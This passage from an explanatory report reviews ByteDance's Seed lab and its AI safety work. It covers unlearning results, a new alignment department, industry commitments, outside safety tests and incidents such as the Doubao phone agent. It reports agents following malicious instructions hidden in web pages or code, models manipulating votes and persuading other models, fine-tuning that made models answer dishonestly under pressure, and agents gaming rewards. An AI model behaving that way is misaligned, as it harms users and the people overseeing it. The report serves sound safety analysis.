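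The saving is large enough to be convincing, but the evidence for better alignment is weaker. With 200 questions, the difference between 7% and 7.5% is a single answer. The version that reached 3% did clearly better than RLHF on this measure, but mostly by producing blank space or meaningless strings. On harmful questions used in training, the full method did slightly worse than RLHF, at 6% against 4%. The moderation model was also trained on the dataset that the harmful examples came from, so it may have missed other kinds of harm.

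Another variant in the study looks more practical. The researchers replaced the unrelated answers with a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it", and the model gave harmful answers to only 3% of the unseen questions while still writing readable text. This is close to ordinary refusal training, but it also trains the model away from the harmful answer.

They also used the method to remove copyrighted text and to reduce false answers. Llama 2 reproduced text from a *Harry Potter* book in 81% of attempts before unlearning and in at most 1% afterwards. On misleading factual questions, the share of false answers fell from 45–60% to 8–13% across the three models. The models had learned to recognise this type of question and stop answering it, rather than to give the right answers.

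The study did not test whether further training would bring back the harmful answers. This matters most for open-weight models such as Seed-OSS, which anyone can download and retrain. Other researchers soon used the method as a baseline, including in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024).

Like Seed's later safety test of Ouro, the unlearning study tested only small models, and only with direct requests. An agent with access to files and accounts can do damage even when nobody asks for anything harmful. Seed's newest safety group has made agents one of its main concerns.

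### The Alignment & Preparedness department

On 13 October 2026 The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, reported on an internal email announcing a new department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team moved into it. "Alignment" means making a model's behaviour match human intentions and safety limits, and "preparedness" means getting ready for the risks that more capable models may bring.

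Seed publicly confirmed the department the next day, when it advertised ten research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. 凤凰网's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026) describes three lines of work from the announcement. Two of the three are building the basics and improving safety training. The basics are rules for how models should behave, a scientific system of safety evaluation, and models that better notice and resist threats. The training work covers every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and part of the approach is to have models automatically attack and defend against one another.

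The remaining line of work concerns unknown risks. Seed wants safety training that carries over to new situations, and ways to detect unexpected problems, block them and trace their causes. This is the most ambitious part of the plan and the hardest to check, because nobody can write a test for a danger they have not thought of. The closest alternative is probably to leave some known types of attack out of training and see whether the model still resists them.

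The department will also build tools to monitor and explain what models do, and environments for testing agents, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The monitoring tools will matter more if models' reasoning becomes harder to read, as Zhu Wenjia expects.

Agents are a natural priority because Seed2.1 already works with files, tools and code in ByteDance's products. 郑 explains that a model that only answers questions can do harm mainly through what it writes, while an agent's mistakes turn into actions. An agent may misunderstand the user, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, document or email. The damage then depends on how much the user has allowed it to do. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, included hijacked goals and misused tools in its late 2025 list of the ten main risks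 for agents. Training can reduce such failures, but companies usually also need to limit an agent's permissions and monitor it while it runs.

The internal email also named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. A model that helps someone make a weapon may be doing exactly what its user wants, unlike an agent that deletes the wrong files. Making models more obedient would help prevent such mistakes but could increase CBRN risks, so a lab has to test for dangerous knowledge separately. Reports of the email do not explain how Seed will do this.

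Seed says it is making this investment because safety and alignment are now core capabilities that decide whether models can be deployed at scale. This motive is believable and in some ways reassuring, because a company is more likely to keep paying for work that helps it sell its products. Business customers, for example, have good reason to refuse an agent that leaks their data. The commercial motive is weaker for CBRN risks, where most of the victims would be people who are not Seed's customers. It is also weak for models that Seed uses only internally, such as agents that help build its next generation of models.

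Seed promised the department computing power and other resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. That would be a strong commitment if Seed keeps it, but the announcement gave no amounts. Ten new researchers are few for a division of roughly 1,000 people, although the size of the team they will join is not public. Zhu did not discuss safety in the December talk, which seems inconsistent with the claim that safety determines whether models can be deployed, though Zhu may have chosen to focus on other subjects.

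The most important unknown is whether the department can delay a release. 郑 notes that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department will take part in release reviews, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. It is also unclear which models and products the department will evaluate, and what would happen if it found a dangerous capability. Its direct line to Wu should at least ensure that its warnings reach the top of Seed. But Wu is also responsible for catching up with the leading labs, and so may have to weigh a safety objection against a launch date. Seed plans to work with outside researchers and independent evaluators, whose findings would be harder to ignore if they could publish them.

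TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a company-level department that ranks alongside Seed and is led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. The department grew out of a global data team, and its reported work is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and checking data for ByteDance's models, so it should not be counted as a second alignment group despite its similar name.

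### Was it the first in China?

The Paper called Seed the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. According to DoNews, The Paper's reason was that other Chinese model teams had mostly placed safety and alignment within their companies' general security and compliance systems. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) and AsiaOne repeated the claim, but both attributed it to The Paper, so they are not independent support.

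The claim may be true in this narrow sense, but Chinese developers had promised to set up specialised safety teams almost two years earlier, in the industry commitments of December 2024. Alibaba has also published a report on its alignment methods, red teaming and content screening, according to *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter's headlines from autumn 2026 mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming their rewards.

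Whether Seed was first therefore depends on what counts as a separate department and as a frontier lab. Being first would be weak evidence that a company does the most for safety, since a team inside a compliance division could have more power over releases than a separate department. AsiaOne's own description, a "rare public disclosure" by a major Chinese developer, is easier to defend.

### Commitments and rules

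It is unclear whether ByteDance has a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or to a halt. The accounts of Seed's October announcement mention no capability thresholds of this kind. Publishing a framework, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy, can make a company's safety plans easier to check.

ByteDance was not among the 16 companies that first signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies the start-up Zhipu as the only Chinese frontier company to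 sign at first. By early 2025 the Chinese signatories were Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

ByteDance's cloud company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, did sign the Chinese equivalent, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, in December 2024, along with 16 other firms. The signatories agreed to name a leader responsible for AI safety, have specialists test models before each release or update, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public about their models' limits and risks. They also promised to research the dangers of new applications such as agents and robots.

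These commitments are broader than the Seoul ones but less strict about the most severe risks. They ask companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but include no promise to stop if a model crosses one. Concordia AI notes that they have no binding enforcement, though a government-affiliated research institute asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and testing by March 2025. The company that sells access to Seed's models signed them, and it is unclear how far its signature binds the division that trains the models. Seed's new department is the sort of team the commitments call for, but the older Responsible AI team may already have met that requirement.

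In December 2025, Douyin and seven other Chinese platforms signed a separate pledge with Beijing's consumer association. MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025) reports that the pledge followed an investigation into undisclosed AI-generated presenters and misleading marketing. The pledge deals with consumer protection and has little bearing on the risks that Seed's department is meant to address.

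On 8 May 2026 China's cyberspace, economic planning and industry authorities jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents as a way to encourage agents as well as to regulate them. According to 郑, the guidelines say that users must have the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to make the final decision themselves, and that an agent must not act beyond what its user has authorised. They also call for limits on agents' behaviour, attack detection, permission controls, supply-chain security and third-party testing. Much of this overlaps with the work of Seed's new department, whose stated aim is for models to complete tasks within safety limits and the user's authorisation. 郑 doubts that regulation alone explains the reorganisation, but the guidelines give ByteDance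 another reason to invest in the safety of its agents.

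## What outside tests and products in use show

### Capability scores

Seed reports that Seed2.1 Pro leads its American rivals on images and trails them on most coding and office work. Outsiders have mostly tested older Seed models, so they can confirm only parts of this.

The most flattering result comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. CryptoRank's *ByteDance's Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude's lead* (2026) reports March 2026 scores from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points. (Dola is the name of ByteDance's assistant outside China.) In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points.

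Arena scores work like chess ratings. If one model leads another by $d$ points, the share of votes it should win, ignoring ties, is:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 39 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 56%, and a lead of 300 to about 85%. CryptoRank also describes the gap in March as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero.

A 56–44 split suggests a much smaller gap than Zhu Wenjia's admission in December that ByteDance was fairly far behind the leading labs. Both could be right, because Arena voters mostly judge short exchanges, while part of the gap Zhu described was in coding, where a model may work for hours and a voter cannot easily check the result. Seed and the leading American labs have released new models since March, so the gap may have changed.

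Outside testing gives some support for Seed's strength with images. Jiang, Lu and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and Xi'an Jiaotong University, tested 37 Chinese and American models released up to September 2025. They found that OpenAI's GPT series was clearly ahead on reasoning that combines text with images, and that Doubao 1.5 Pro was competitive. Seed now claims to lead in this area with a much newer model, which the study did not cover.

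A better check would be for one outside organisation to run the same broad set of tests on every model, as the firm Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index. Its page *Doubao Seed Code* lists a context length but no overall score for the coding model that ByteDance released in November 2025. Seed2.0 and Seed2.1 also seem to have no public score on the index, so most of Seed2.1's published results lack independent confirmation.

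### Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety tests

The most detailed outside safety results for Seed models come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open-weight Seed-OSS-36B alongside eight other models. They stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, two weeks before Seed2.0 came out.

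The table shows four of their tests for seven of the ten models. The last test appears twice, first without a safety reminder and then with one. On every test, a lower number means a safer result.

| Model | Cyberattack score (0 to 1) | Changed another model's opinion | Manipulated a vote | Misled by malicious outside code | Same test, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.170 | 82% | 94% | 88% | 83% |
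| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.075 | 91% | 92% | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.190 | 96% | 88% | 94% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.063 | 89% | 71% | 88% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 83% | 65% | 84% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 99% | 77% | 86% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.161 | 99% | 93% | 95% | 3% |

For the cyberattack score, each model worked as an agent in 32 isolated practice environments, with up to five attempts at each. The score is a weighted sum:

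$$\text{score}=0.2A+0.3B+0.3C+0.2D$$

Doubao's success rate was 0.35 against single machines ($A$), 0.26 against networks of several machines ($B$), 0.07 in attacks that need several linked stages ($C$), and zero against machines with up-to-date defences ($D$).

Doubao came fourth of the ten models, but three others were within 0.017 of it, and solving one more single-machine task would have added about 0.012 to its score. It is safer to place Doubao in a middle group, well behind Claude and GPT-5.2. Seed-OSS is the worst performer according to the study's text, but Kimi K2 and Grok-4 have lower scores in its table. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model can fail such a task through lack of skill or by refusing to take part.

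In the persuasion tests, each model tried to influence another AI model through conversation, so the results don't measure its effect on people. Of the ten models, Doubao had the lowest success rate at changing opinions and the highest at manipulating a vote, which makes it difficult to call it either persuasive or unpersuasive. Although it changed opinions least often, its average effect on them was larger than that of four other models, because it tended to move them a long way when it succeeded.

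The results for malicious code matter most, given Seed's focus on agents. Liu and colleagues gave the models outside code that contained something harmful, and measured how often they failed to handle it safely. At first, every model failed more than 80% of the time. When the researchers added an explicit safety reminder to the instructions, Claude's and Gemini's failure rates fell to about 3%, but Doubao's fell by only five percentage points and Seed-OSS's did not fall at all.

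It is unclear whether the Seed models overlooked the danger or noticed it and carried on. Either way, a business using Doubao-Seed-1.8 as an agent could not have relied on written warnings and would have needed to restrict what the agent could run. Doubao did better on a related test, which measured how often agents doing sensitive tasks reused unsafe tools they had made. Its rate before the reminder was 32%, the second lowest, but the reminder did not lower it.

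The researchers also retrained four open-weight models, including Seed-OSS, on ordinary instructions mixed with incorrect medical answers. They then measured how often each model, under pressure, contradicted what it had said when asked neutrally. When incorrect answers made up 1% of the data, this kind of dishonesty rose by roughly 24 percentage points in Seed-OSS and 30 in a Qwen model. All four models became less honest, so the weakness is not specific to ByteDance. Still, someone who downloads Seed-OSS could easily damage its behaviour, even by accident.

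### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to track models from 15 developers. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, the platform gives each model a capability score for its performance on tasks such as finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also gives each model a safety score, based on tests such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its safeguards and answers honestly.

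The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. This is a sensible way to assess misuse risk, because a model without dangerous knowledge needs fewer safeguards. But a weak model with poor safeguards can get a similar index to a powerful model with good ones. These models would need very different remedies, so the index is most useful alongside the two scores.

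The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in every area, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The index stayed low for the GPT and Claude families. It rose and then fell for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models in every area except loss of control, and rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan on biological risks. Concordia AI's summary of the report did not single out any ByteDance model.

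Later editions suggest that the risks have kept growing. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The headlines of these announcements describe the field as a whole and do not name models, so they do not show whether Seed's risk index rose or fell between the first report and version 2.0.

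### Where ByteDance is missing

Several of the best-known safety comparisons include little or nothing about Seed. The security company Gray Swan publishes a report on each model it tests in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 reports by early December 2026. Its benchmarks measure, among other things, how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The rates were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The tracker's front page shows no Seed result. Comparable figures for Seed2.1 would be especially useful because Seed's new safety department has listed these risks among its concerns.

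The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does not cover ByteDance. In the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek an F.

ByteDance received no grade, and the other companies' results don't show what its grade would have been. Some indicators, such as those on the Seoul commitments and safety frameworks, suggest where it might have struggled. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than independent leadership on safety. ByteDance is subject to the same regulations. Its new department came four months after the evidence deadline, so the conclusions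 could be different in a later edition.

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including ByteDance, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The firm could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had results available by the day of release. Developers may keep test results private, so these figures do not measure how much testing they do. The count also treats minor updates and flagship models alike, and the published totals do not give separate figures for ByteDance.

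DeepSeek has recently tried a more open approach. It paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. A paid evaluator may still want to be hired again, but these terms remove the most obvious ways for a company to influence a report. They would be a good starting point for Seed's promised work with independent evaluators. It is unclear whether ByteDance has commissioned anything similar.

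### Seedance and other people's characters

Products in use can reveal problems that a benchmark misses, but they rarely show how common they are. The data company QuestMobile counted about 157 million monthly users of the Doubao app in August 2025. If each user had one conversation a month, a failure in one conversation per million would occur about 157 times a month. A list of incidents therefore cannot show whether Doubao is more or less reliable than an assistant that has fewer users or that journalists watch less closely.

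The video generator Seedance 2.0 caused the largest dispute. In February 2026, users made realistic videos of copyrighted characters and of actors who had not given permission. According to the OECD's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 AI Sparks Hollywood Backlash Over Copyright Infringement* (2026), Disney and Paramount sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters, and actors' unions objected. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026) reports that Japan opened an investigation into possible rights violations and inappropriate content. Both entries are AI-generated summaries in the OECD's database of AI incidents, so they are better evidence that people complained than that the complaints have legal merit.

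ByteDance's promise implies that the original safeguards could have been stronger, but it is not an admission of infringement, and the studios' letters are only accusations. Open questions include whether ByteDance or the user is responsible for a video that copies a character, and whether the new safeguards work.

Blocking the unauthorised use of people's likenesses is hard, because a filter that blocks an actor's name will not stop someone from uploading the actor's photograph. The system would have to recognise the face and also work out whether the person had consented, which it cannot tell from a photograph. CryptoRank later said that Seedance 2.0 had gone global without the United States. The dispute with Hollywood is an obvious possible reason, though ByteDance has faced many other difficulties in the country.

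### The Doubao phone agent

In late 2025 ByteDance put Doubao on a smartphone as an agent that could operate other companies' apps for the user. Major Chinese apps soon restricted or blocked it. The OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* (2025) lists suspended accounts, app crashes and worries about privacy. In response, ByteDance switched off some of the agent's functions in financial and gaming apps.

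The privacy concern is that such an agent reads the screen, which may show private messages or a bank balance. An app may also struggle to distinguish the agent from software that a thief is using to control the phone. These are good reasons for caution, especially with payments. But app companies also have a commercial reason to resist, since users may never see their advertisements if an agent orders dinner or compares prices for them. The account suspensions do not show which motive mattered more.

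The case also shows that a user could authorise an agent to act in an app whose owner refused to allow it. The idea that an agent is safe if it stays within its user's authorisation is central to both Seed's stated aims and China's guidelines of May 2026, but it does not cover this conflict. A better-aligned model would not resolve it either. ByteDance reduced the possible damage by pulling back from financial and gaming apps, but this did not settle who should decide what an agent may do inside someone else's service.

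### The intern who sabotaged model training

In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models. Chinese social media posts claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

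ByteDance said that the intern worked in its commercialisation technology team and disrupted a research project there, without affecting its large language models or any commercial product. If so, the affected models were not Seed's, although people often describe the case as an attack on Doubao. The main evidence for this is ByteDance's own statement, and the company had an interest in making the damage seem small.

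The incident was a failure of internal security and has little to do with how a finished model behaves. It shows that someone in a junior post could disrupt a training project at ByteDance in 2024. There is no public information on whether Seed was better protected at the time, or is now.
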